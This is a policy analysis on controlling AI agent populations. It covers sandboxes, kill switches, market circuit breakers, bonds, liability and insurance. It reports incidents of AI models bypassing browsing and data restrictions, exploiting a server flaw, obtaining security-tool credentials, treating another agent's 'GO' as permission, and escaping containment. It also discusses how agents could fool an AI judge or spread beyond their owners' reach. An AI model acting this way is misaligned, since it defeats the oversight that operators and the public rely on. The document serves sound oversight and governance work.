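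Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website, ran commands on a server by exploiting a basic flaw, and got around restrictions on data and on its own browsing tool. Some cases involved US government websites, but Anthropic judged the real-world impact to be minimal. Southern's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (2026) reports that the company has cut live web access for its internal evaluations. Europa Press' *Anthropic desconecta de internet sus evaluaciones de IA* (2026) adds that the ban will last until Anthropic can guarantee control of its agents. The ban does not cover ordinary internal use, where some of the behaviour occurred.

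Outside testers need strong isolation too. On 28 July the UK's AI Security Institute detected unusual data transfers during an evaluation of OpenAI's models. According to OpenAI, the institute stopped the related tests, isolated the machines and contained the activity within about an hour of detecting it.

By November OpenAI was relying less on isolation alone. It now monitors all internal uses of its models that involve tools, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026). The system automatically stops a training job if a monitor detects that the model has reached the internet, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).

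OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* assigns sandboxes mainly to the research stage. It emphasizes alignment tests and close monitoring more for internal use, and protection against misuse and misalignment more for public release. The leakage problem makes some shift away from sandboxes unavoidable. A model can learn to browse on saved copies of web pages, but an agent that books flights for customers has to reach the airline's real website.

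## Slowing, halting and shutting down agents

An agent with access to real websites and bank accounts can do harm that no sandbox will contain, so people also need ways to stop it. They don't always have to shut it down completely. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) describes a range of measures that a developer can take when a released model turns out to be dangerous, with emergency shutdown as the most drastic. With a population of agents, people can also act on the links between them. But different organisations control these measures, and every measure disrupts some legitimate work.

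### From rate limits to cutting off computing power

| Measure, from mild to extreme | Who can take it | What it can break |
|---|---|---|
| Rate limit | The agents' owner, the model's supplier or a platform | Honest bursts of work, such as orders before a holiday |
| Higher transaction costs | A market's operator | Small trades that were barely profitable |
| Quarantine | The owner or a market's operator | Work that other agents are waiting for |
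| Revoked credentials | Whoever issued the credentials | Every other program that uses them |
| Halt of one fleet | The owner, or the supplier of its model | The owner's business and its customers' orders |
| Market-wide pause | The market's operator, or a regulator with the legal power | Everyone's trade, including attempts to repair the damage |
| Withdrawal of computing power | A cloud provider | Everything else the customer runs there |

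Rate limits give human overseers more time to respond to a fault. If 2,000 purchasing agents can each place 30 orders a minute, a shared fault could produce 60,000 bad orders in the first minute. A limit of three orders a minute per agent would reduce that to 6,000. There should also be a limit for the whole fleet, or the owner could cancel the effect by running ten times as many agents.

A market's operator can also temporarily raise the cost of each transaction. Suppose two groups of agents keep reselling the same goods to each other and make a fifth of a cent on every sale. A one-cent fee would turn each sale into a loss, while a company paying $180 for a translation would hardly notice it. The fee works only on agents that respond to costs. Some of the July agents gave up their own chance of passing a test to help the group, so a small charge might not have deterred them.

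A quarantined agent can keep running without contact with other agents, which preserves its memory for investigators. Revoking an agent's credentials also leaves it running, but the services it used will reject its requests. A service such as a bank can revoke an agent's access without the owner's consent. The side effects depend on how carefully the owner issued the credentials. Nearly half of the organisations in Otsuka and colleagues' figures let their agents share access keys, and revoking a misbehaving agent's key there would cut off every agent that shares it.

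An owner can usually stop its whole fleet, and a model's supplier can do the same by refusing to serve that customer. Only an operator with authority over every participant can pause a market, and the open internet has no such operator. A cloud provider can switch off the machines without understanding the agents, but that may also take down the customer's website and records. If the provider erases the machines instead of suspending them, it also destroys the evidence.

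Milder measures are worth taking on weaker evidence. Suppose a suspected fault could cause $5 million of damage. A halt that costs $50,000 and prevents all of it is worthwhile if the chance that the fault is real exceeds 1%. A rate limit that costs $500 and prevents nine tenths of the damage is worthwhile if that chance exceeds about 0.01%. When harm builds up gradually, staff can therefore slow a fleet on suspicion and halt it if they find stronger evidence. Slowing achieves very little when the harm is sudden, as when an agent is about to delete a company's only database.

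### The flash crash and stock exchange circuit breakers

Circuit breakers are rules that automatically slow or halt activity when a measured quantity passes a limit. US stock exchanges adopted them after the crash of 1987. During the flash crash of 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones index fell by about 9% before it recovered. The first limit for a market-wide halt was a fall of about 10%, so the halt never took effect.

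A joint investigation by the US Securities and Exchange Commission and Commodity Futures Trading Commission described a program that was selling about $4.1 billion of futures contracts for a fund company. The program aimed to make up 9% of recent trading volume, regardless of price. High-speed trading firms bought the contracts and quickly resold them to one another, which raised the volume and caused the program to sell faster. In one 14-second period, these firms traded more than 27,000 contracts but together bought only about 200 more than they sold.

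A safeguard at the futures exchange then paused trading in these contracts for five seconds. Buyers returned and the contracts' price began to recover. The pause did not apply to the shares and funds that traded elsewhere, and a few of those briefly sold for a cent. Exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at prices that had moved by over 60%.

Regulators responded with rules that apply to every US exchange. Since 2013, a share may not trade outside a band around its average price over the previous five minutes, usually 5% either way for large companies. If its price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading in that share stops on every exchange for five minutes. All trading stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 index falls 7% from the previous day's close. A 13% fall stops it again, and a 20% fall ends trading for the day.

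It is harder to establish whether such halts calm a market. The 7% rule stopped US trading on four days in March 2020. The fall did not reach 13% on any of those days, and a study by the exchanges concluded that the halts had calmed the market without harming it. But the exchanges were assessing their own rules, and nobody can observe how the market would have moved on those days without the halts.

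China had a much worse experience in January 2016. Its new rule paused trading for 15 minutes after a 5% fall and closed the market for the day after a 7% fall. On 7 January, prices fell by 5% within the first 15 minutes. When trading resumed, the fall reached 7% within a couple of minutes. Regulators suspended the rule that evening, after it had closed the market twice in four trading days.

Economists call this rush towards a limit the magnet effect. Traders who expect a halt have a reason to sell before it starts, even if they would otherwise have waited. Avanidhar Subrahmanyam showed in a 1994 model that this early selling can make prices more volatile. In a later model by Hui Chen and colleagues, volatility rises as the price approaches the limit, which makes a halt more likely.

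The two countries' results may differ because the Chinese limits were so close together. After the first pause, a further fall of two percentage points would stop everyone from trading until the next day, whereas the American rules leave six points between the first halt and the second. The evidence seems to favour short pauses with widely spaced limits, though it comes from only a few episodes.

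### What carries over to agents

The pause in 2010 could be as short as five seconds because it was automatic. A person would have needed longer than that to read an alert. Tomašev and colleagues include circuit breakers in their plan for agent markets, and the strongest argument for circuit breakers is that they act faster than people can.

The flash crash also shows that a rule can fail when it relies on a misleading measure. The selling program used high volume as a sign of plentiful buyers, but much of the volume came from a few firms passing the same contracts around. The number of messages between agents would be an equally ambiguous trigger. How fast agents create other agents, or how fast money leaves the market, would probably be a better one.

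Agents could also produce a magnet effect. Suppose a sandbox economy suspends withdrawals for a day once owners have taken out 10% of its currency within an hour. When the total reaches 8%, every owner has a reason to withdraw immediately, and their agents can do so within seconds. A steady cap on withdrawals per minute gives owners less reason to hurry, because it slows withdrawals but never suspends them.

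Separate halts can also disrupt whatever depends on the halted parts. On 24 August 2015, US exchanges paused trading in individual shares and funds nearly 1,300 times. Traders struggled to value a fund when some of the shares it held were not trading. Agents likewise depend on one another's output, so if a market quarantines the agent that supplies exchange rates, a thousand others may keep using outdated rates.

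Many of the conditions that make trading halts workable on stock exchanges are missing from an agent economy. US shares trade on a known list of exchanges that must all obey the same halt, but an agent that one platform suspends can continue on another. Nobody can undo an agent's leak of a customer list the way an exchange can cancel a mistaken trade. Investors can generally wait 15 minutes to sell their shares, but a hospital may not be able to wait that long for the agents that order its blood supplies. A market-wide pause would therefore need exemptions, and harmful activity could continue under them.

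### Stopping work that an agent has passed on

Suppose a retailer's restocking agent creates a search agent and a payment agent. The search agent hires another company's agent to translate suppliers' offers. The payment agent writes a small program that checks a price every hour and places an order whenever it drops. An employee notices strange orders and stops the restocking agent. The other three agents and the program keep running because they have received no signal that the task is over.

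Stopping agents one at a time can fail if any of them can create replacements, so the retailer's software should first block the creation of new agents. It can then follow the delegation chain from the restocking agent to everything that agent started, cut off each agent's access to the model, revoke credentials, stop scheduled programs and cancel payments that have not gone out. Afterwards, someone has to look for activity missing from the record of the chain, such as a program that an agent started through a shared service, because the halt will not have stopped it.

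Alternatively, the owner can rely less on complete records by giving every agent a permission that soon expires unless someone renews it. To stop the group, the owner stops renewing. Suppose permissions last one minute and each agent renews those of the agents directly below it. An agent whose own permission is about to expire can still renew the next agent's for another minute, so a group five levels deep could take five minutes to stop. If no permission can outlast the one above it, the whole group stops within a minute. But with permissions this short, even a brief fault in the renewal system also stops legitimate work.

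Neither method gives the retailer control of the translation agent, which belongs to another company. The retailer can cancel the job and ask the owner to stop the agent. The owner must be able to verify the request, or anyone could halt a competitor's agents by faking one. Orders to resume need at least as much protection. In July an agent took another agent's "GO" as permission to continue, so people should give these orders through a channel that agents cannot write to.

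### Restarting without repeating the damage

A sudden halt can corrupt data, leave processes behind and create new security weaknesses, according to *California AI Kill Switch Order Sets Nov 16 Deadline* (Mills, 2026). Mills describes a good shutdown as one that leaves a system in a safe state and preserves the data needed to diagnose the fault.

If a halt stops 1,000 agents just after each has sent $200 but before it has recorded the payment, a careless restart could send another $200,000. Banks and shops already prevent such duplicates by giving every payment a unique number and rejecting any number that arrives twice. Agents also need to save their progress at points where no step is half finished. Prices and permissions may no longer be valid after the halt, so agents must check them again. Restarting agents in small groups reduces the risk of an immediate second surge.

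OpenAI has had to do this with research jobs. After the July attack, it restored a limited, more secure way of running code fairly quickly and prioritized moving safety and alignment work into its new, more secure environments. After the escape in September, it decided not to resume training the model involved and planned a new training run instead, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026).

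Abandoning a partly trained model is expensive, but resuming training from a saved copy can bring back whatever caused the problem. Similarly, an owner that restarts a fleet of agents with their saved notes intact may restore the plan that made the halt necessary.

### Thirty minutes and thirty-five seconds

OpenAI has published two time limits for stopping its own systems. The first, from August 2026, gives responders half an hour to show conclusively that a severe alert is false. If any doubt remains, they should pause the activity. In June, by contrast, staff had let a suspicious test continue.

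The second limit applies to the system that carries out the decision. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system, announced in November, that stops a research job's model output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), OpenAI's monitoring system sends Control Room the ID of the job to be stopped. The next time that job requests output from a model, the server checks whether the job still has permission and refuses if it doesn't. The delay of up to 35 seconds comes from temporary copies of these permissions, and OpenAI is trying to eliminate it.

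Control Room also "fails closed". If it breaks down, or if someone switches it off or tampers with it, the servers refuse all requests from the jobs it covers until it is working again. This is valuable because agents obtained credentials for one of OpenAI's security tools in July. According to 凤凰网, Control Room covers all of the company's frontier research jobs, while its public services run on a more centralised system with separate emergency procedures.

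Failing closed suits research, where an unnecessary stop mainly wastes time and money. It would be a dangerous default for agents that help run a power grid, because a fault in the control system would then stop the agents and could cause a blackout. Such agents need a simple backup that keeps the grid stable while they are off.

Cutting off a model's output stops an agent from choosing its next step, but a program it wrote and started earlier can keep sending files. A full halt also has to stop such programs on the machines where they run.

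To see how much these delays could matter, suppose 100 agents double in number every ten minutes. After t minutes, there are 100 × 2^(t/10) agents.

| Time until the halt | Growth | Agents, starting from 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 35 seconds | 4% | 104 |
| 30 minutes | 8-fold | 800 |
| 1 hour and 35 seconds | 67-fold | about 6,700 |
| 3 hours | 262,144-fold | about 26 million |

The third row combines OpenAI's targets of 30 minutes for an alert, 30 minutes for a decision and 35 seconds for the halt. Eliminating the 35-second delay would reduce the growth only from 67-fold to 64-fold, so faster detection and decisions would help far more than a faster halt.

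Computing power would usually run out long before the last row. If the owner had enough for only 10,000 agents, this population would reach that limit in about 66 minutes. Growth would then stop, but the agents might have displaced other work, including monitoring. The July agents spread more slowly, and they did so by joining a conversation instead of copying themselves. The number of agents that had posted on the main message board rose from one to 53 within three hours, doubling roughly every half hour.

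A working automatic stop avoids the wait for a human decision. TechSpot reports that when the automatic stop failed during the September escape, a person acknowledged the alert within three minutes, but nobody stopped the run manually until two and a half hours later. A person who expects the software to stop a job has little reason to look again, so the alert should stay open, even after someone acknowledges it, until there is evidence that the job has stopped.

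### Agents beyond any owner's reach

The July agents ran mostly on OpenAI's own computers, and the company could end their runs. Agents that had copied themselves to machines across the internet, or whose owner refused to cooperate, would be much harder to stop. Cloud providers could still withdraw computing power from the agents they recognised, but shutting down 90% of a population that doubles every ten minutes would set it back by only 33 minutes if the remaining agents could find new machines.

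*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025), from the American policy research organisation RAND, describes four runs of an exercise about a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. Participants acted as the senior officials who advise the US president on national security, and had to recommend a response.

The participants favoured very different responses depending on whether they suspected China, terrorists or a rogue agent. These responses could not be combined, so the participants stressed the need to identify the attacker quickly. A government can threaten another state or negotiate with it, but neither approach works on agents that nobody directs. Retaliating against a country whose computers the agents had merely taken over could start a second crisis without ending the first.

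Many participants thought that current capabilities would be insufficient. Some of this pessimism came from the scenario, which assumed that the agents had spread widely before the officials met. Participants might have been more hopeful about a smaller outbreak. Smith and colleagues report three priorities for preparation: faster analysis of AI systems and cyberattacks, more resilient critical infrastructure, and a detailed response plan. Resilience helps no matter who is responsible, so a government can rely on it while investigators are still looking for the source.

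Michael Vermeer, who co-wrote the exercise, also assessed global technical countermeasures for RAND in 2025. None could dependably remove agents that had already spread around the world, and the most drastic could do immense harm to the public. A government would have good reason to hesitate to use them, and the agents could keep spreading in the meantime. The practical lesson is to stop agents while their owner still controls the machines they run on.

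### Who may use a kill switch?

The organisation that can stop agents most quickly is usually the one that loses most by stopping them. If a fleet has a suspected fault that could cause $5 million of damage, and a halt costs $50,000, society gains from a halt when the chance that the fault is real is above 1%. An owner that expects to pay for only a tenth of the damage gains only when that chance is above 10%. When the chance is between 1% and 10%, a public authority might want to stop a fleet that its owner would rather keep running.

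California officials have started to consider giving the state such a power. Kuang (2026) reports in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* that on 18 September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to propose new AI safety rules, reviving the idea of a kill switch from a bill he had vetoed in 2024. Mills reports that Executive Order N-9-26 gave the Government Operations Agency and the Governor's Office of Emergency Services until 16 November to make recommendations. One question was whether the law should require developers of the most advanced models to build an emergency shutoff that independent experts can test.

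The recommendations Newsom released on 19 November include letting state officials order the immediate emergency shutdown of AI systems they consider dangerous, according to Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026). This goes beyond the question of building a shutoff, because a company could have a well-tested switch that only its own staff may use. The recommendations are not law, and Newsom's term ends in early January 2027, so the legislature and the next governor will decide whether to adopt them.

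Members of Congress were also working on an "AI Kill Switch" bill in August, according to *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), a news article on Rep. Lieu's website.

In *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, Klaassen and Frazier (2026) object that these proposals leave the most important matters "dangerously unclear". Lawmakers have not settled who would activate the switch, what it would shut off, or when using it would be justified. Each of these decisions changes what the switch can do.

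A shutdown order could cover one training run, one customer's fleet or every use of a model. The broadest order might be the only way to contain a flaw shared by all copies, but it would also cut off hospitals and power companies that use the model safely. The bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024 would have required developers to consider possible disruption to critical infrastructure. It also limited the shutdown requirement to models and modified versions under the developer's control. That limit is realistic because no developer can switch off an open-weight model on someone else's computer, but it excludes the copies that would be hardest to stop.

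Choosing who decides means trading speed against protection from misuse. An official who could act alone might shut down a company's agents by mistake or under political pressure. Requiring several people to agree makes both less likely but takes time. If three officials must approve an order in turn and each takes 20 minutes, the population that doubles every ten minutes grows 64-fold before the order goes out. A law could instead let one official impose a short pause and require a court or a panel to approve anything longer. The American market rules similarly impose brief automatic halts for moderate falls and close the market for the full day only after an extreme one.

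The evidence needed for an order should also depend on how much the order would stop. OpenAI's rule of pausing whatever staff can't clear within 30 minutes is reasonable for a single research job, even if most alerts turn out to be false. The same rule could cause frequent outages if officials applied it to a model that millions of people use, and people would soon press them to drop the rule. A state agency would also know less than the company at the start, so it might need direct access to the company's monitoring records to judge an alert in time.

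A kill switch would itself be a target, because anyone who stole the means to use it, or forged an order, could shut down every service that depended on the model. The switch therefore needs strong authentication and a way to reverse a false order quickly. Neither should pass through systems that the agents can reach. Even a secure switch would be limited by jurisdiction. California, for example, can give orders to companies that do business there, but it would need other governments' help to stop agents running on a foreign company's machines.

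## Bonds, taxes, liability and insurance

An owner that expects to pay for only a tenth of the damage its agents cause will tend to stop them too late. Bonds, taxes, legal liability and insurance can all raise that share. They can work even when no one inspects every action, because they give the owner a financial reason to be careful.

### How large a bond has to be

Before an agent takes on a risky task, its owner can deposit money with a third party. The owner loses this bond if someone finds that the agent misbehaved, and otherwise gets it back. Suppose misconduct brings the owner a gain G, the chance of detection is p, and the bond is B. The owner keeps the gain either way but loses the bond with probability p, so the bond deters misconduct only if

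pB ≥ G

With G = $10,000 and p = 5%, B must be at least $200,000. If the owner also has to return the gain when caught, the minimum falls only to $190,000. Better detection helps far more, since at p = 50% a bond of $20,000 is enough.

Bonds of this size are expensive for large fleets. A thousand agents would need $200 million in deposits, and an owner that could otherwise earn 5% on the money would give up $10 million a year. A single bond for a whole fleet would be cheaper but would deter less. If one $200,000 bond covers 20 agents and all of them misbehave, they gain $200,000 in total. The chance that at least one gets caught is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%, so the owner expects to lose only about $128,000. The bond therefore has to grow with the fleet, and whoever sets it has to know which agents share an owner.

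### Who decides that an agent misbehaved?

Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues built a bond system that mostly avoids this question (*Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance*, 2026). The company that provides an agent publishes rules that a program can check, such as a list of addresses the agent may email, and deposits a reserve on a blockchain. Software logs the agent's tool calls and sends the user a signed hash of the log after each one. A user who finds a violation files a claim with a small bond, which discourages baseless claims. The company then has three days to send the log to an independent verifier. If the log is missing or doesn't match the hashes, the user wins, so destroying evidence doesn't help the company.

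In tests on three benchmarks, the system caught 63.6% of the runs that contained violations and wrongly flagged 6.7% of those that didn't. When agents also recorded permissions and similar information in a structured form, it caught 79.8% and wrongly flagged 7.4%. The results varied widely. The system caught more than 90% of successful attacks in one benchmark, where the researchers could write rules against known attacks. It at first caught only 16–19% of violations by customer-service agents, but better records raised that to about 60%.

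In one false alarm, a user asked an agent to email hotel details to his wife and supplied her address, which was not on the approved list. If customers claimed on every false alarm, a company with 1,000 harmless runs a day would make about 70 payouts a day. A dishonest provider could also trigger violations in its own sessions and empty the reserve before real victims filed claims. The system doesn't cover work that an agent passes to others without the logging software, which would exclude much of an agent economy.

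Fixed rules also can't settle whether an agent was negligent. Tomašev and colleagues would leave that decision to an "independent AI overseer", which could send a forfeited bond to the victim or to an insurance pool. An AI judge can consider context, but its mistakes change how large the bond must be. If monitoring finds 5% of misconduct and the judge recognises 80% of the cases it receives, p falls to 4% and the required bond rises to $250,000. If agents find an argument that always persuades the judge to clear them, p falls to zero and no bond is large enough to deter them.

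Wrongly taking bonds would drive away honest owners. A judge that wrongly took a $200,000 bond after 1% of tasks would cost an honest owner an average of $2,000 per task. Owners should therefore be able to appeal to a person. Reviewing only disputed cases would take far less labour than reviewing every action.

### Fees on clutter and chatter

A bond against misconduct doesn't suit actions that are harmless once but harmful in bulk. For these, economists recommend a corrective, or Pigouvian, tax, which charges people for the harm they impose on others. Tomašev and colleagues propose such a charge for adding entries to a shared database that agents search for information. An agent that fills the database with near-duplicates makes everyone else's searches take more computation and return less accurate results, so the fee would rise with a new entry's similarity to verified ones.

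Suppose a completely duplicate entry costs other users two cents in total, and the fee for each entry is two cents multiplied by its redundant share. An agent that adds 100,000 entries pays $1,900 if they are 95% redundant and $200 if they are 10% redundant.

But an entry can be useful even if it closely resembles an earlier one. A correction that changes a drug dose from 50 mg to 5 mg repeats almost everything in the faulty entry, so it would incur nearly the highest fee. So would a second laboratory's confirmation of an important result. A careless agent could reduce its fee by padding its entries with new but meaningless text. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that redundancy is sometimes desirable and that different uses would need different measures of value. Corrections and confirmations could be exempt from the fee, but someone would have to check that they were genuine.

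Tomašev and colleagues also suggest a very small tax on interactions between agents, modelled on proposals to tax financial trades. The tax would discourage agents from haggling endlessly, checking prices constantly or probing one another for weaknesses. At a tenth of a cent per message, an agent that asked for a price every second would pay $86.40 a day, while one that asked every hour would pay 2.4 cents.

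Rapid negotiation can be useful, however. In their paper on virtual economies, Tomašev and colleagues suggest that it might help people's assistants reach a consensus. Suppose the assistants of 200 residents are scheduling use of their building's car chargers. If each assistant messages all the others once in each of 20 rounds, they send 796,000 messages and pay $796 in tax. They might settle for a worse schedule to save money, or the wealthier residents' assistants might outlast the rest. The tax would also discourage agents from double-checking instructions or reporting faults, so those messages would need an exemption.

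A tax this small would not have stopped the July attack, because the agents would have paid only about $70 for their 70,000 messages and files. A tax high enough to deter them might have made ordinary cooperation unaffordable. Agents can also avoid a tax on messages by leaving notes in shared files.

### Liability when many agents contributed

Legal liability lets victims recover their losses and gives owners of AI agents a reason to prevent harm. The simplest cases involve one company and one system, as when Air Canada had to honour a refund policy its chatbot had invented. But if agents from several companies contribute to a loss, there may be no single agent whose action explains it.

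Tomašev and colleagues compare this problem with corporate law, which can hold a firm liable as a single entity instead of its employees. The comparison works well for one company's fleet, because the company has assets and a legal identity. A group of agents with many owners has neither, and it may exist for only an hour. The law would have to either create an entity that could pay damages or divide them among the owners.

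How liability is divided among the owners affects how careful each one is. Suppose agents from four companies are about to cause $1 million in harm, and any one company could prevent it for $300,000. If each had to pay a quarter of the damages, preventing the harm would save each company only $250,000, so none would have enough reason to act. If the law made one company liable for the full amount, that company would gain from preventing the harm.

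*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) discusses "exclusive" liability for catastrophic AI failures, under which victims may sue only one designated company. That company can usually still seek reimbursement from the other companies involved. The operator of an agent market would be a natural choice because it sets the rules and sees much of the traffic, but it might then exclude useful agents to protect itself.

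*Agents of Chaos* finds no established legal doctrine for failures of autonomous agents, but it describes two ways legal scholars have suggested that existing law could hold developers liable. Under product liability, victims could claim that an agent's design was defective. Under unjust enrichment, a court could make a company give up profits it had earned unfairly at others' expense.

*Acting with AI* (2026) proposes a "Reasonable Agent Standard" and would use logs of an agent's interactions to help decide who is responsible. *The Agent Economy* (2026) would begin by holding an agent's creator or operator fully liable, then gradually rely more on insurance and on money staked by the agents. It raises the concern that fully liable owners would keep their agents under tight control, though this seems more like an advantage for preventing catastrophes.

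Contracts can weaken liability. Hua and colleagues note that OpenAI's and Anthropic's 2025 business terms cap the companies' liability at 12 months of fees, with some exceptions. Under such a cap, a customer that paid $50,000 a year and lost $5 million could recover at most 1% of its loss. The cap generally doesn't bind people who never signed the contract, but they may struggle to prove what happened if the company holds the logs. Liability can even make such evidence harder to obtain. Trout and colleagues warn that companies may bury the findings of their own investigations to avoid creating proof of negligence.

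### What insurers require and what they exclude

An insurer that would have to pay for an agent's mistakes has a reason to examine the agent before covering it. It can ask what the agent may do without approval and test how it responds to attacks, then set a premium, demand changes or refuse cover. If a market admits only insured agents, an agent that is refused cover cannot enter. *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents* (2025) suggests that regulators could require a minimum level of insurance, with higher premiums for systems that have more agency, especially in sensitive fields.

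Medicine offers an encouraging precedent. Malpractice insurers and American anaesthetists pooled their claims data to find safer practices, and doctors who adopted them paid 15–25% less for insurance. Patient deaths fell from about one in 10,000 in the 1970s to one in 100,000 in the 1990s. Trout and colleagues consider this programme and similar efforts a major cause of the improvement. They have an interest in the subject, because three of them, including Trout, work for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which maintains a certification standard for agents.

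Many general business insurers are moving to exclude AI instead. Their older policies often cover AI by default because they don't mention it. In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which drafts standard American policy forms, introduced optional exclusions. *Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons, 2026) explains that the broadest one excludes injury and damage "arising out of" generative AI, defined as a trained model that can create content, including text or code. Current agents run on such models, so a court could read the exclusion as applying to almost anything an agent does. In *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*, Jergler (2026) quotes a lawyer who sees more insurers asking state regulators for permission to use these forms. According to Trout and colleagues, regulators have approved more than 80% of the AI exclusion forms insurers have filed.

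Cyber insurers are mostly clarifying their policies rather than adding exclusions, according to Claims Journal's *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026). Their policies usually cover a specific security event, such as an intrusion. A company might let an agent into its network to repair security flaws, and the agent might exploit one and expose private data. It could be unclear whether the policy covered this, because there would be no conventional hacker and perhaps no unauthorised access at the start.

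Specialist insurers are starting to fill the gap. Trout and colleagues found AI policies with limits of up to $50 million. *Cowbell launches standalone AI agent liability policy for SMEs* (Rosanes, November 2026) reports on a policy for smaller firms. Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading* (2026) describes Harbor, a start-up that wants to monitor all of a company's agents, block harmful actions and insure the remaining risk. By monitoring the agents, such an insurer would learn much more than it could from an annual questionnaire.

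Insurance can also make owners less careful, since someone else pays for their mistakes. Insurers can counter this by making the owner pay the first part of each loss and by refusing claims when the owner has switched off required safeguards. The July tests ran without monitors that OpenAI used elsewhere. An insurer that knew about the tests could have made those monitors a condition of cover.

Shared models are a harder problem for insurers. Suppose an insurer sells 1,000 policies, each with a 1% annual chance of a $1 million claim. It expects to pay $10 million a year. If the claims are independent, it will pay more than $20 million in well under 1% of years. If one shared flaw causes all the claims, the insurer will pay nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $1 billion in the remaining year. Trout and colleagues report that three companies supply the models for more than 80% of deployments,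 so insurers have good reason to worry about shared flaws.

### Careful agents and certificates

Careful agents often cost more to run because of their safety checks, but buyers who can't recognise a careful agent won't pay extra for it. The worse products then drive out the better ones, which economists call adverse selection. The following invented figures show how this happens.

| | Careful agent | Careless agent |
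|---|---|---|
| Cost of doing a job | $1.80 | $1.40 |
| Value to the buyer, after expected losses from mistakes | $2.00 | $1.50 |

If half the agents are careful and buyers can't tell which, a job is worth $1.75 to them on average. At that price the careful agents lose money and leave. Buyers then pay no more than $1.50, which the careless agents still accept. Careful work disappears from the market even though every buyer would have paid enough for it.

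The safety certificates that Tomašev and colleagues propose are meant to prevent this. If a certificate added five cents to the cost of a job, a careful agent could charge up to $2.00 and still make a profit. But if the test were poor and half of the careless agents also passed, a job by a certified agent would be worth only $1.83 on average, less than the $1.85 it would cost a careful agent, and the careful agents would leave again.

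Insurers face a similar problem. If they charge everyone the average premium, careful owners may find it too expensive and go without cover, leaving insurers with the riskier owners. A good test would help insurers charge careful owners less.

Existing AI standards differ in how much testing they require. According to Trout and colleagues, ISO 42001, an international standard for managing AI, requires reliability testing but doesn't set a passing score. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company's AIUC-1 sets passing scores and requires retesting every quarter. Stan (2026) reports in *Lovable gets AI agent certification backed by Lloyd's insurance* that Lovable was the first coding-agent platform to earn AIUC-1 certification, which comes with insurance from the Lloyd's market. An insurer that loses money when a certified agent fails has a reason to insist on a demanding test, but testing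 a single agent can't show how thousands will behave together.

### Where money stops working

A company can't lose more than it owns. Suppose its agents have a one in 10,000 chance each year of causing $100 billion in damage. The expected damage is $10 million a year, so society would benefit if the company spent up to that amount to remove the risk. If its assets are worth only $1 billion, its own expected loss is $100,000 a year, and it has little financial reason to spend more. A bond has the same limit, because a company can't deposit more money than it can raise.

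Insurance would raise the limit, but not enough. Trout and colleagues expect private insurers to offer some cover for AI catastrophes costing less than about $50 billion, and almost none above that. They suggest that the leading AI companies form a mutual (an insurer owned by its customers), which would give each company a reason to watch the others. Investors could take on some of the risk by buying catastrophe bonds, which lose their value if a specified disaster occurs. Governments would have to cover most of the largest losses.

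The Price-Anderson Act already provides a system of this kind for American nuclear power. Private insurers cover about the first $500 million of an accident, the industry jointly covers about $13 billion more, and the government is the last resort. In return for covering AI catastrophes, a government could demand security measures and greater openness. Without such conditions, its promise to pay might encourage companies to take more risks.

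Compensation cannot revive the dead or restore human control that has been permanently lost, and after the worst catastrophes there might be no court to award damages and no one to collect them. Financial measures can help only by changing what companies do beforehand. Ordinary liability is badly suited to this because it usually requires actual harm, and Claims Journal notes that the recent incidents in which agents escaped from tests and attacked companies caused no reported damage. The legal scholar Gabriel Weil, one of Trout's co-authors, proposes letting courts award extra damages after a near miss, based on the catastrophe it could have caused. If an incident had a one in 10,000 chance of causing $100 billion in damage, the extra award would be $10 million, though the two sides would strongly dispute that probability.

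Insurers have the same difficulty with premiums. Twenty years without a catastrophe would be almost certain at an annual chance of one in 10,000, but would still happen about one time in 20 at an annual chance of 14%. The expected annual cost of $1 billion in cover would be $100,000 in the first case and $140 million in the second. Trout and colleagues point out that nuclear insurers set remarkably accurate prices by the 1970s with very little data, and propose using technical tests to make up for the lack of past claims. However, nuclear plants change slowly, while the length of tasks that AI agents can complete doubles about every four months, by Trout and colleagues' own figures.

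All four instruments also assume that someone who cares about money can change what the agents do. Owners usually care, and can respond with better training, tighter permissions and more monitoring. Agents may not care, and the July agents would probably have been indifferent to a fine on their accounts. OpenAI did care, but it didn't know what its agents were doing. A larger penalty might have led it to monitor those tests from the beginning, but could not have stopped an attack that OpenAI hadn't noticed. If agents escaped their owner's control altogether, nobody who feared losing money could stop them.

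## Laws, public authorities and proposals for stricter limits

Bonds and damages make harm expensive. Governments can also require precautions before any harm occurs, or ban an activity whose worst outcome no company could pay for. As of December 2026, few government rules on advanced AI are binding. The binding ones mostly apply to developers of large models or to particular uses of AI, and none of the main ones directly addresses harm from interactions between different owners' agents.

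### Human oversight in the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the European Union's 2024 AI Act contains the best-known legal duty of human oversight. It covers "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants, score borrowers or keep critical infrastructure safe. A company that sells such a system must design it so that people can understand its limits, notice when it behaves oddly, override its output and stop it safely. The design must also help them stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. Under Article 26, the organisation that uses the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

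These articles cover nearly everything that makes a human approval meaningful, but they don't set out how long a reviewer should have for each case. A regulator who objected to a reviewer approving hundreds of actions an hour would have to argue that the reviewer can't oversee them "effectively", the word that Article 14 uses.

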